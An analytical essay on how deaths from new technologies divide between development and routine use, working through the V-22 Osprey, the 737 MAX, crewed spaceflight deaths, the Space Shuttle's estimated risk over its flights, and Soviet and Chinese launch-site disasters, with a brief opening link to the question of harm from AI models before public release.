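# How deaths from new technologies divide between development and routine use

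## How the share of deaths in development is defined and computed

By July 2025, 65 people had died in accidents involving the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. The Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025) puts 30 of those deaths before 2007, when the military declared the aircraft ready for initial operations, and 35 after. Nobody died in a crash during testing of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner, but 346 people died in two crashes in airline service. The first happened seventeen months after the aircraft began carrying passengers, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

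The question is how deaths from a new technology divide between the period when people are still building and testing it and the period when it is doing its intended job. People ask this about AI because much safety testing of AI models happens just before public release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a powerful model could also do harm while its developer is still training it or using it in-house. The record of older technologies offers some evidence of how often harm comes that early.

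### Terms and formula

Development covers design, ground testing, prototype operation and test flights, until a regulator, customer or armed service accepts the system for its intended work. Routine use is operation for that intended work after acceptance, including maintenance and training. The development share is the number of deaths in development divided by the total in both phases. It is 46% for the Osprey (30 of 65 deaths) and 0% for the 737 MAX (0 of 346).

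One can compute the same share for major losses, meaning the destruction of a vehicle, a launch pad or a reactor core, whether or not anyone died. The two shares can differ widely because prototypes usually carry few people. Suppose five prototypes of an airliner crash with two pilots aboard each, five production aircraft later crash with 100 people aboard each, and no one survives. Development then accounts for 10 of 510 deaths (about 2%) and 5 of 10 major losses (50%).

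Exposure is the amount of activity that could have gone wrong. Analysts measure it in units such as flights, flight hours or reactor-years, and the choice of unit can change the measured risk considerably. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) estimates that landing takes up about 1% of the time on a typical short flight and cruise takes up 57%. Of the 31 fatal accidents between 2016 and 2025, 11 happened during landing and 3 during cruise. Per minute, a fatal accident was roughly 200 times as likely during landing as during cruise. Compared with an airline that flies long routes, a test programme made up of short hops will therefore tend to look worse per hour than per flight.

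A hazard rate is the number of accidents or deaths per unit of exposure. For the Marine Corps version of the Osprey, the Congressional Research Service reports 2.56 "Class A" mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for fiscal years 2015 to 2024. A mishap is Class A if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or causes at least $2 million in damage, so this is a rate of serious accidents, not deaths.

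Reliability engineers use the term more strictly. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, defines the hazard rate as the rate at which items that have survived to time t fail in the next instant:

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

Here F(t) is the probability that an item has failed by time t, and f(t) is the corresponding probability density. The handbook reserves the term for items that are not repaired. For items that are repaired and returned to use, which better describes an aircraft or a reactor, it uses "rate of occurrence of failures". The looser sense is good enough for sorting deaths by phase, since the calculation needs only an average, namely the deaths in a phase divided by the exposure in that phase.

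Now write hD and hU for deaths per unit of exposure in development and in use, and eD and eU for the exposure in each. A rate multiplied by its exposure gives back the deaths, so the development share S is

S = hD·eD / (hD·eD + hU·eU)

A hypothetical type of aircraft flies 100 million hours, of which 10,000 are test hours. One person dies per 100,000 hours of routine use, and 50 die per 100,000 hours of testing. Five people then die in testing and about 1,000 in routine use, so the development share is 5 of 1,005, or about half a percent. The share is small, even though testing is 50 times as dangerous per hour, because only one flight hour in 10,000 is a test hour. At the same death rates, testing would have to make up one flight hour in 51 for the deaths to divide evenly.

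*Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* describes a similar point in public health, Geoffrey Rose's observation that many people at a small risk can produce more cases of disease than a few people at a high risk.

The share also depends on the date of the count, although the formula doesn't include one. Exposure in development stops growing at acceptance, but exposure in use grows for as long as the system stays in service, and each death in service lowers the share. On the day a type enters service, its share is 100% if anyone has died in development and undefined if nobody has. If the sponsors cancel the project before that day, the share permanently remains 100% or undefined.

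### When development ends

Development seldom has one obvious end date. It could end when a regulator certifies the technology, when the maker delivers the first example, when a customer trains crews, or when the first ticket is sold. Suppose four people die in a prototype of a transport aircraft. After the regulator certifies the type, six more die when an airline crashes one on a training flight, before the type has carried any paying passengers. Ten people die in later service. Development's share of the deaths is 4 of 20, or 20%, if it ends with certification, and 10 of 20, or 50%, if it ends with the first paying flight.

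Under the definition above, the share is 20%, because the certificate counts as acceptance and training after it counts as routine use. The nearest military equivalent of a certificate is a declaration that the first units are ready to operate, and squadrons may train on an aircraft for a long time before that declaration. The same kind of training crash could therefore count as development for a military aircraft but as routine use for an airliner.

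How borderline deaths are classified matters more when the total is small. Boeing groups maintenance tests, ferry flights, training and demonstrations together. From 1959 to 2025, this group accounted for 190 of the 30,434 deaths aboard commercial jets, or 0.6%. Counting them all as development deaths would barely change the industry-wide share, but in a programme with twenty deaths, the classification of one training crash can largely determine the share.

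Compilers of published accident statistics often choose which accidents to count without saying so. Boeing leaves out accidents in experimental flight tests. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, analysed Osprey accidents from the year of initial operational capability onwards, which excludes the 30 earlier deaths. A development share computed from such figures would be zero, however many people had died in testing.

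The danger may not drop on the day of acceptance. NIST describes an early failure period that begins when a customer first uses a product and typically lasts from several weeks to a few months. The failure rate starts high and falls quickly. Deaths in this period count as routine use under the definition here, although someone studying how well the makers understood their machine might prefer to group them with testing.

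### Whose deaths count

Deaths aboard the aircraft are easy to count, but accidents also kill ground workers, passers-by and rescuers, and some victims die much later. Boeing counts a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the accident, and it lists people killed outside the aircraft separately. On passenger flights, far fewer people are killed outside the aircraft than aboard. Cargo flights have killed 398 people outside the aircraft and 289 aboard since 1959, so a count limited to those aboard would miss more than half. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure likewise reports the death of a diver who was trying to recover bodies from the first 737 MAX crash separately from its figure of 346 deaths.

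Radiation makes the problem much worse, because most of the deaths attributed to it may come decades later and nobody can tell which cancers it caused. Suppose an experimental reactor fails and two operators die at once. A firefighter dies three months later, and scientists estimate from the doses in a nearby town that the radiation will eventually cause 27 cancer deaths. Ten workers later die in ordinary industrial accidents at power stations built to the finished design. Development accounts for 2 of 12 deaths (17%) if only immediate deaths are counted, but 30 of 40 (75%) if the firefighter and the estimated cancer deaths are included.

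I would not call either figure wrong, but they differ in kind.

The 17% counts named people with known dates of death, while most of the 75% comes from a model of how dose relates to cancer and would change under a different model. A count has to apply the same rule to both phases, so it should include estimated cancers from the prototype only if it also includes estimated cancers from the power stations.

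Deliberate killing raises a similar difficulty. Boeing excludes sabotage, hijacking and military action, which makes sense for a study of accidents. Applying the same exclusion to a military aircraft would raise the development share, because it would remove combat losses, nearly all of which would fall in routine use.

### One design, a family or a whole industry

The last choice is the unit of analysis. Suppose a manufacturer develops three related helicopters, cancels Model A after a fatal test flight, and puts Models B and C into service.

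| Invented helicopter | Deaths in development | Deaths in routine use | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Model B | 0 | 44 | 0 of 44 (0%) |
| Model C | 2 | 48 | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Whole family | 8 | 92 | 8 of 100 (8%) |

The pooled share for the family is 8%, but the average of the three models' shares is about 35%, because the average gives Model A's six deaths as much weight as Model C's fifty. A list of helicopters in service would omit Model A, and the pooled share would fall to 2 of 94, or about 2%. The pooled share is suitable for showing where most of the deaths fell. The range from 0% to 100% across the models is more informative than either the pooled share or the average about what to expect from the next design.

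Families of related models also make it harder to separate development from routine use. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the 737 MAX as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that regulators first certified in 1967, so its designers had half a century of airline service to learn from. Some of what they knew came from accidents to earlier versions. Deaths in those accidents count as routine use of the older aircraft, even where the lessons helped in developing the newer one. The line is harder still to draw for a whole industry, since one could reasonably treat the entire first generation of machines as a trial for the next.

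### The share and the hazard ratio

The hazard ratio is the hazard rate in development divided by the hazard rate in routine use, hD/hU. It measures how dangerous an hour of testing was compared with an hour of use. The development share measures where the deaths fell. Rearranging the formula shows how they are connected:

S / (1 − S) = (hD / hU) × (eD / eU)

The ratio of deaths in development to deaths in use equals the hazard ratio multiplied by the ratio of exposures. Development can therefore account for 50% of deaths in a programme with equal hours of testing and use and equal danger per hour, or in one with one hour of testing for every 10,000 hours of use, if testing is 10,000 times as dangerous per hour.

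So the Osprey's 30 and 35 deaths cannot by themselves give a hazard ratio. If the fleet had flown ten times as many hours after 2007 as before, the ratio would be about 8.6, and if it had flown fifty times as many, about 43. These multiples are hypothetical, but they show why a share near one half is not evidence that testing and service were about equally safe.

The hazard ratio is more useful than the development share to someone deciding whether to board a prototype. A planner who wants to know which phase will produce most of the deaths needs the share and some idea of how widely people will use the technology. Neither number transfers easily to a new technology, and the share also changes with commercial success. If twice as many aircraft are sold and the hazard rates stay the same, the development share falls even though testing was just as dangerous.

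Small counts make the hazard ratio hard to estimate. According to NIST, the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures, not the number of items tested, so five failures among ten items give a more precise estimate than two among a thousand. Test programmes often have one fatal accident or none. If an airliner has one fatal crash per million hours in service and is 50 times as dangerous per hour in testing, the expected number of fatal crashes in 2,000 test hours is 0.1, and the chance of having none is about 90%. Such an airliner would usually have a development share of zero, as the 737 MAX does, despite the higher hourly risk in testing.

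## Crewed spaceflight and the Space Shuttle

Nineteen people have died on spaceflights, out of about 800 who have flown. That is few enough to list every accident and see how much each one affects the result. The table follows the US convention that space begins at 80 kilometres (50 miles), but it also includes the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke up before reaching that height. Below the nineteen, the table lists five people who died in tests on the ground or lower in the atmosphere.

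| Accident | Deaths | What happened | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 1, April 1967 | 1 | The parachute failed on the first crewed flight of a new Soviet spacecraft | Development |
| X-15, November 1967 | 1 | A rocket-powered research aircraft went out of control and broke up | Development |
| Soyuz 11, June 1971 | 3 | A valve opened in space and the cabin lost its air | Routine use |
| Challenger, January 1986 | 7 | A booster seal failed and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch | Routine use |
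| Columbia, February 2003 | 7 | Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing, and the Shuttle broke up on re-entry | Routine use |
| **Deaths in flight** | **19** | | |
| Altitude chamber, March 1961 | 1 | Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber | Development |
| Apollo 1, January 1967 | 3 | Fire swept through the cabin during a rehearsal on the launch pad | Development |
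| SpaceShipTwo, October 2014 | 1 | A private spaceplane broke up on a test flight in the atmosphere | Development |
| **All deaths** | **24** | | |

Soyuz 1 and the X-15, which never entered service, are easy to classify. Soyuz 11 is harder. It was only the tenth crewed Soyuz flight, but its crew had just spent three weeks aboard a space station, and carrying crews to and from a station was by then the spacecraft's job. Bondarenko died in a 15-day endurance experiment three weeks before the first human spaceflight. The experiment was part of the preparation for flying a spacecraft, although it did not test one.

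The table leaves out five American astronauts who died in four crashes of training jets between 1964 and 1967. One jet hit a goose, one crashed in bad weather, one had a control failure, and one crashed during landing practice. These were military jets already in service, facing the ordinary hazards of jet flying, so the deaths belong in a count for those aircraft. Counting them under development would raise its share of deaths from 7 of 24 (29%) to 12 of 29 (41%). The table also leaves out a Russian cosmonaut who drowned in 1993 while practising for a water landing, since no spacecraft failed there either. If included, he would count under routine use, because he was training for a spacecraft in service, and development's share would be 7 of 25 (28%). Deaths among ground crews belong with rockets and launch sites.

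The choice of rule matters far more than any of these marginal cases:

| Rule | Development share |
|---|---|
| Deaths in flight only, with the Shuttle in routine use | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| The same, plus the test deaths | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| The same, but with Challenger counted as a development loss | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| The same, with both Shuttle accidents counted as development losses | 21 of 24 (88%) |

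Including ground tests raises the share of deaths attributed to development from 11% to 29%. Judging the Shuttle to have still been in development raises it to 88% without adding any deaths to the count.

Counting accidents instead of deaths also changes the split. If Shuttle flights count as routine use, five of the eight fatal accidents (63%) happened in development. Those five killed seven people, or 1.4 per accident, while the three accidents in routine use killed 17, or 5.7 per accident. Test crews were small, and one of the development accidents killed a man who was alone in a chamber. Each of the two fatal Shuttle flights carried seven people.

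### How the FAA draws its lines

Companies that sell seats on spacecraft in the United States must tell their passengers how many people have died or been seriously injured on earlier flights. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses private space launches, publishes the figures and the rules behind them in its *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2024). As of February 2024, the record listed 400 American flights with people aboard, five catastrophic failures and 20 people dead or seriously injured. Sixteen of the 20 died: fourteen on the Shuttle, one in the X-15 and one in SpaceShipTwo. The four survivors were SpaceShipTwo's other pilot and the three astronauts who breathed toxic fumes while descending from the Apollo–Soyuz mission in 1975.

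The FAA keeps a human spaceflight record and a vehicle record. The human spaceflight record includes every flight with a person aboard, whether before, during or after "verification", the stage at which an operator shows that the vehicle works in flight. The vehicle record begins with verification and also includes flights with nobody aboard. It therefore omits any deaths in the earliest test flights, while the human spaceflight record combines test and service deaths in one total. Calculating the share of deaths that occurred in development requires looking at the individual accidents. On the FAA's list, that share is 2 of 16 deaths (13%) if the Shuttle is counted as in routine use, and 16 of 16 if it is counted as in development.

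Apollo 1 is missing from both the numerator and the denominator because the FAA leaves out accidents that happen when no launch is intended. The fire broke out while the three astronauts were sealed in their spacecraft for a rehearsal, a few weeks before the planned launch date. The FAA would have counted the same fire on launch day, even if the rocket had never left the pad, because its record for a launch day starts when the occupants are first exposed to the vehicle's hazards. This rule is sensible for informing passengers, who will not take part in rehearsals, but it excludes the deadliest development accident in the table from a count of development deaths. Including Apollo 1 raises the American share from 2 of 16 to 5 of 19 (26%).

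The FAA counts SpaceShipTwo's fatal 2014 flight as suborbital because the vehicle was flying under rocket power. Lists of spaceflight deaths usually leave out the crash because the pilots were not trying to reach space that day. The FAA does not count glide tests or the crews of carrier aircraft, so it would not have recorded a death in either case.

### When the Shuttle stopped being a test vehicle

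The Shuttle accounts for 14 of the 24 deaths, so the overall result depends on whether its flights count as development or routine use. Its winged orbiter launched attached to a large fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters, then landed on a runway and was reused. NASA, the US space agency, first launched the Shuttle in April 1981. On 4 July 1982, when the orbiter Columbia landed in California after the fourth flight, President Ronald Reagan told the crowd, "The test flights are over," and said that from the next flight "the Columbia and her sister ships will be fully operational" (Reagan Library, 1982).

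Twenty-one years later, after Columbia broke up on re-entry, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) called the Shuttle "a developmental vehicle that operates not in routine flight" but in dangerous exploration. It also described the Shuttle as "still in its early flight-test stage" between Reagan's speech and the Challenger accident, whatever NASA called it.

The board gives two reasons for declaring the Shuttle operational early, neither of which has much to do with safety. First, NASA wanted the president to approve a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle still counted as developmental. Second, Europe's Ariane rocket was competing for commercial satellites. NASA was offering launches for $42 million, less than a third of their cost, and launches were easier to sell on an operational vehicle than on an experimental one.

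The Shuttle was less proven than the word "operational" implies. NASA tested the engines, boosters, tank and orbiter separately on the ground and relied on calculations to certify the complete vehicle. It had flown earlier American spacecraft to orbit without a crew, but it never did so with the Shuttle. On the first flight, Columbia lost 16 of its heat-resistant tiles and another 148 were damaged. NASA had expected to prepare an orbiter for its next flight in 10 working days, but by the end of 1985 the average was 67 days. Managers increasingly accepted parts that performed below specification because earlier flights had come back safely.

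The Columbia accident board's executive summary, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, lists the "mischaracterization of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the organisational causes of the accident, along with schedule pressure and years of tight budgets. The "operational" label is hard to separate from the schedule pressure, because a vehicle that everyone agreed was experimental would have no backlog of commercial customers. By the end of 1985 the Shuttle had 44 orders waiting.

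The Columbia Accident Investigation Board formed its view after two fatal accidents, so adopting it risks circular reasoning. If a crash is evidence that a vehicle was still in development, crashes will tend to be counted as development accidents, and the development share will drift towards 100% for any vehicle that crashes. The board did have evidence that doesn't depend on the crashes, such as the long turnaround times and the lack of experience. By 2003 people had launched about 4,500 rockets towards orbit, whereas they built more than a million aircraft in the first 50 years of aviation. But this argument is too broad to separate development from routine use. Later in its report the board extends it to all human spaceflight, which "must be viewed as a developmental activity". Soyuz 11 would then be a development accident as well, and the share would be 24 of 24.

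An official declaration has the opposite weakness, since its sponsors can make it early for their own reasons, and every later death then counts as routine use. But nobody can change its date after an accident. If acceptance ends development, the Shuttle's development ended on 4 July 1982, none of its 14 deaths occurred during development, and the development share for crewed spaceflight is 29%. The risk on each flight is a better guide than the declaration to whether engineers understood the vehicle by then.

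### How dangerous the early flights were

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011), who worked at NASA, estimated the risk of selected earlier Shuttle flights in hindsight. Hamlin reran NASA's probabilistic risk assessment for each flight, with the Shuttle's design as it had stood at the time. The assessment is a model that lists the ways an accident could happen, gives each a probability and combines them into an overall chance of losing the crew and vehicle. By 2011 it drew on 30 years of flights and two accident investigations.

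The analysis put the chance of losing the crew and vehicle at 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for STS-133, the third-last flight. Orr (2015), who had worked on the Shuttle's software, reports both figures in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), a news report on an earlier version of the analysis, gives a slightly higher chance of disaster, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. According to the news report, managers at the time had believed the chance was 1 in 100,000, and engineers had thought it closer to 1 in 100.

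Hamlin found no appreciable improvement in safety over the first 25 flights, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. On this estimate, the Shuttle was about as dangerous after Reagan's declaration as before it. Four safe test flights were too few to reliably distinguish a high risk from a low one. The chance of four safe flights in a row is about 71% if the risk is 1 in 12 per flight, and more than 99% if it is 1 in 1,000.

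The later figures also need some caution. With the 1 in 9 and 1 in 10 odds, the Shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, as it did. This suggests that either NASA was fairly lucky or the model, which its makers had revised in light of two disasters, overstates the early danger.

Hamlin describes the Shuttle's risk as staying level for long stretches and then dropping suddenly, mostly after accidents. The usual models of reliability growth instead assume that risk falls a little with every flight, as engineers find and remove faults one at a time. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports the size of the main drops: the redesign after Challenger cut the estimated risk by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

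Owen's *Shuttle Propulsion System Major Events and the Final 22 Flights* describes the engineering changes behind those drops. After Challenger, engineers changed the booster joint so that it opened less under pressure, added another seal and fitted heaters to keep the joint warm. After Columbia, they redesigned the parts of the fuel tank that had shed foam. The energy of the debris impacts that cameras and inspections detected fell roughly a hundredfold.

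The estimated risk also rose by about 80% in December 1998, when NASA launched flight STS-88 with a tank whose new foam came off more readily. NASA had applied this foam without Freon, a gas that a federal directive required it to stop using. An unpublished analysis that year had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 234. Foam damaged Columbia's wing a little over four years after STS-88. A follow-up article, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), focuses on such increases, including those caused by reducing safety margins to improve performance.

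Service can add faults as well as expose them, and the Shuttle's software is a small-scale example. Orr describes an error that engineers found in July 1984. They learned how serious it was only from a hardware test in late August, just before the first flight of the orbiter Discovery. Under certain timing, which Orr gives a 1 in 6 chance, the computers could delay the commands that separate the boosters and the fuel tank. The error came from changes that had accumulated since the first Shuttle flight, so the four test flights could not have found it, however carefully they were run. NASA delayed the launch by two days to install a correction.

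Other errors had been in the software from the start. In March 1986, six weeks after Challenger, programmers found one that had flown on 24 of the 25 missions. In an emergency involving a rare combination of engine failures, it could have cut off fuel to the orbiter's control jets. By Orr's count, the main flight software still contained more than 300 errors at that point, most of them presumably minor. NASA found them over the next 25 years.

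### Known and underappreciated risk

A distinction drawn by Benjamin and colleagues helps explain why the official estimates were so much lower than the retrospective ones. They divide the risks of a new system into known risks, which analysts have identified and estimated about correctly, and unknown or underappreciated risks, which nobody has thought of or which people have considered but judged too unlikely to matter.

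One analysis estimates how much of the Shuttle's risk an assessment at the time would have missed. It starts with Hamlin's list of accident scenarios for the first flight, which includes the two that later killed crews, booster failure and debris striking the orbiter during ascent. It then replaces the probabilities of these two with the much lower values that applied at the end of the programme, after the redesigns. The result approximates the estimate of an analyst in 1981 who got everything else right but had no reason to worry about the seals or the foam. The estimated risk of the first flight drops from about 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42. The gap was wider just before Challenger's last flight, when the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given at the time. By the 87th flight, the ratio was about three.

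The factor of five is an estimate based on another estimate, and it assumes that Hamlin's model is right and that a good assessment in 1986 would have missed only the two dangers that later caused accidents. Neither calculation includes any other dangers that went unrecognised for the whole programme and never caused an accident.

One estimate from the time is close to the 1 in 42 chance of losing a Shuttle that remains after excluding the seals and the foam. In a longer version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues list analysts' predictions over the years. In 1982 a consulting firm used engineering judgement to put the chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another firm made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. NASA's own partial assessment in 1995 gave 1 in 131, which is further from 1 in 42, so more years of flying did not by themselves make the predictions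 better.

Engineers knew about the risks that caused both accidents but underestimated them. They knew before 1986 that cold could stop the booster seals from working, and before 2003 that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. They misjudged the probabilities partly because earlier flights had survived the same problems, and partly because nobody had checked the models of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding attribute much of the optimism in the Shuttle risk assessments to the neglect of human causes. Such assessments multiply the failure rates of components, but the root causes of launch failures are more often bad tests, bad checks and ignored warnings.

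Extending development with more test flights would therefore not necessarily have prevented either accident. Test flights are good at revealing unforeseen dangers but less good at correcting the belief that a known danger is tolerable, and a run of safe flights can even strengthen that belief. Each flight that came back with worn seals gave NASA information about the seals, but managers took it as reassurance.

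Benjamin and colleagues also suggest how much to add to a new system's calculated risk before it flies. For a system like the Shuttle, with new technology, schedule pressure and a management that treated cost and schedule as at least as important as safety, they would add about four times the calculated risk. They would add nothing once a system has made at least 125 flights and its risk has levelled off. The Shuttle made 135 flights, so by this standard it matured about ten flights before it retired and was still immature when Columbia was lost on the 113th flight.

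### How much of the risk fell on the test flights

Two accidents are too few to show how risk was spread over 135 flights, but a fitted curve gives a rough idea. Benjamin and colleagues approximate the Shuttle's early risk with an exponential. The probability of losing the vehicle on flight n is

p(n) = 0.13 · exp(−0.018n)

Under the formula, the risk of losing the vehicle halves about every 40 flights. The first four flights, all test flights, have loss probabilities of 0.128, 0.125, 0.123 and 0.121, which add up to 0.50 expected losses. The probabilities for all 135 flights add up to 6.5, so the four test flights account for about 7.6% of expected losses.

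The test flights account for a smaller share of the expected deaths than of the expected vehicle losses because they carried crews of two. The FAA counts 817 people launched on the Shuttle, including repeat fliers each time they flew. Subtracting the eight on the test flights leaves 809 on the other 131 flights, or about 6.2 per flight. If everyone aboard dies when a vehicle is lost, the expected deaths are about 1 on the test flights and 37 afterwards.

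It helps to compare this with a Shuttle that never became any safer:

| Assumption | Test flights' share of expected losses | Test flights' share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk on every flight | 4 of 135 (3.0%) | 8 of 817 (1.0%) |
| Risk falls along the fitted curve | 0.50 of 6.5 (7.6%) | 1 of 38 (2.6%) |

Because the risk fell over time, the test flights' share of expected losses is about two and a half times what it would be at constant risk, but it is still small because there were only four test flights. If two losses were expected in the other 131 flights, each test flight would have needed a 50% chance of destroying the vehicle for the four to account for half the expected losses.

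Benjamin and colleagues fitted the curve to the early flights, when underappreciated risk was much larger than known risk, so using it up to flight 135 extends it well beyond the data. The curve is also smooth, whereas Hamlin found that risk changed in steps. It ends close to Hamlin's estimate, at 1 in 87 on the last flight against 1 in 90 for STS-133, but it starts too high, at 1 in 8 instead of 1 in 12. Using 1 in 12 for all four test flights would lower their expected losses from 0.50 to 0.33. The 7.6% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

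A larger problem is that the curve predicts six or seven losses and there were two. If the curve were right and the flights independent, the chance of two losses or fewer would be about 4%. NASA may have been lucky, but it seems more likely that the curve overstates the risk. NASA also could not have run the programme as the formula describes, because it built only five orbiters that went to space. Six or seven losses would have used up the fleet, and Congress would surely have stopped the flights before then.

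The test flights' share of the total depends on the shape of the fitted curve, not its height. If the real risk was less than a third of the fitted value on every flight, which would bring the total down to two, the test flights would still account for 7.6% of it. But if the excess is mostly in the early flights, where the fit starts too high, their true share is lower.

The share of expected losses that falls in development depends heavily on where development ends, as the share of actual deaths did. If development ends with the Challenger accident, it includes 25 flights, which account for 2.6 of the 6.5 expected losses, or 40%. If it ends after 125 flights, the share is 98%. NASA's four-flight test programme was short by any standard except that of earlier spacecraft, and a short test programme leaves most of the early danger to be discovered in service.

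### Flights in 2025 and 2026

Between the start of 2025 and 24 November 2026, 22 spacecraft took off with people aboard, and everyone survived. That brought the total to 417 crewed flights since 1961, counting a few that failed to reach space and three that launched empty to bring a crew home. About half of the recent flights took crews to or from space stations, and many of the others were short tourist trips. The 22 flights add exposure, nearly all in routine use, but don't change the shares in the tables.

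Two recent test flights count as development. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew to the International Space Station in June 2024. After thruster failures and helium leaks, NASA sent the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. In 2026 Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon on the first crewed flight of NASA's Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule.

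China had a comparable scare in routine use. After a crew's spacecraft was damaged, China launched Shenzhou 22 uncrewed to give them a way home. A count of deaths omits both this episode and Starliner's, although both are some evidence of how often serious trouble arises.

The totals are so small that one different outcome can noticeably change the development share. Had the Artemis II crew died, it would have risen from 7 of 24 deaths (29%) to 11 of 28 (39%). In 1983 an escape rocket pulled two cosmonauts away from a burning Soyuz launcher two seconds before it exploded. Had they died, their deaths would have counted as routine use, and the development share would have been 7 of 26 (27%).

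Benjamin and colleagues quote a 2014 warning from NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, that the actual risk of the new Artemis rocket and capsule, especially on early flights, "could be significantly higher than the calculated" risk. If the Shuttle's fivefold gap between calculated and actual risk applied to a spacecraft with a calculated risk of 1 in 100, the actual risk would be 1 in 20. One safe flight around the Moon does little to show which figure is right, because a crew facing a 1 in 20 risk would still have a 95% chance of coming home.

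## Rockets: launch-site disasters and early-flight failures

Most rockets carry nobody, so the people they kill are usually on the ground. Some work on launch crews, and others live near the flight path. Seven accidents account for most of the ground deaths in lists of space accidents.

| Accident | Low estimate | High estimate | What happened | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16, Baikonur, October 1960 | 54 | 300 | A Soviet missile exploded before its first test launch | Development |
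| Long March 3B, Xichang, February 1996 | 6 | 100 | A Chinese rocket veered off course on its first flight | Development |
| VLS-1, Alcântara, August 2003 | 21 | 21 | A Brazilian rocket exploded during launch preparations | Development |
| SpaceShipTwo engine test, Mojave, July 2007 | 3 | 3 | Nitrous oxide exploded in a test of a spaceplane's rocket system | Development |
| Kosmos-3M, Plesetsk, June 1973 | 9 | 9 | A Soviet rocket exploded after a cancelled launch | Routine use |
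| Vostok-2M, Plesetsk, March 1980 | 48 | 48 | A Soviet rocket exploded during fuelling | Routine use |
| Long March 2E, Xichang, January 1995 | 6 | 6 | A Chinese rocket exploded in flight and debris fell on people below | Routine use |
| **Deaths in development** | **84** | **424** | | |
| **Deaths in routine use** | **63** | **63** | | |

Development's share is 84 of 147 deaths (57%) with the low estimates and 424 of 487 (87%) with the high ones.

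Most of that spread comes from the R-16 explosion. The Soviet government admitted to 54 deaths in 1989, and the figure of 300 comes from a 1965 newspaper report that relied on a spy. The casualty list that officials drew up within days is better evidence than either. According to RussianSpaceWeb's history of the accident, *Nedelin's disaster*, the list recorded 74 dead at the pad and 49 injured. Sixteen more people died of their injuries and searchers found two more bodies, bringing the total to 92. The number is still in dispute. A state commission arrived at 78 in 1994, and Russia's space agency quoted 126 in 2010.

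Development accounts for 122 of the 185 deaths (66%), counting 92 for the R-16 and the official six for the Long March 3B. It accounts for a majority only because of the R-16 explosion, without which its share would be 30 of 93 (32%).

### The R-16, October 1960

The R-16 was a new intercontinental missile. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted to launch it before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November 1960. The launch had previously been planned for July 1961, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

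The crew fuelled the missile on 23 October with propellants that ignite on contact with each other. It leaked more than 140 drops a minute, which managers judged acceptable as long as someone contained the leak. They had no procedure for draining the tanks, and the propellants were so corrosive that a drained missile could not have flown.

Later that day the crew sent a command to burst the membranes sealing a propellant line in the second stage. Because of a fault in the control panel, membranes in the first stage burst instead. After that, the missile could stand fuelled for only two days. Within minutes, explosive charges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off by themselves, and a device that distributed electrical power failed. The commander of the test range later said his team had proposed draining the missile and that his superiors had refused.

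On 24 October the crew ran tests and launch preparations at the same time. After one series of tests, they left the sequencer, the switch that activated the missile's systems in flight order, in its post-launch position. They had also connected the onboard batteries and burst the second-stage membranes, so only one valve kept the propellants out of the second-stage engine.

Someone in the command bunker noticed the sequencer's position and reset it to zero. As it moved back, the sequencer triggered the command that opened the valve. The second-stage engine lit at 18:45, about half an hour before the planned launch, and its flame burst through the first-stage fuel tank directly below.

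About 250 people were near the missile, including Nedelin, who had been sitting 15 to 20 metres away. The perimeter fence and melting tar slowed those who ran. Mikhail Yangel, the chief designer, survived because he had gone for a cigarette.

Investigators blamed the explosion on a design flaw that allowed the valve to open during launch preparations. They concluded that resetting the sequencer before connecting the power would have prevented it, and they criticised the managers for trusting the missile too much. The R-16 first flew successfully in February 1961.

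### The Vostok-2M, March 1980

The Vostok-2M had been flying for 16 years with only one failure in flight. The rocket that exploded at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, would have been about the seventieth to launch.

On the evening of 18 March, 141 military personnel were at the pad preparing to launch a satellite that would intercept electronic signals, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Site 43 for Soyuz rockets in Plesetsk*. The rocket exploded just after they finished loading hydrogen peroxide. Most surviving witnesses placed the first blast in the upper stage, from which fire spread down the side and set off the rest of the rocket. Forty-four people died in the fire and four more in hospital.

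The official inquiry blamed the crew, many of whom were dead, concluding that one of them had done something unauthorised and ignited material soaked in liquid oxygen. The following year, another crew at Plesetsk narrowly avoided a similar explosion. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Facilities of Plesetsk Cosmodrome*, a new investigation traced the danger to a valve containing materials that could explode on contact with hydrogen peroxide. Other accounts blame lead solder in the fuel filters. A government commission cleared the first crew in 1999.

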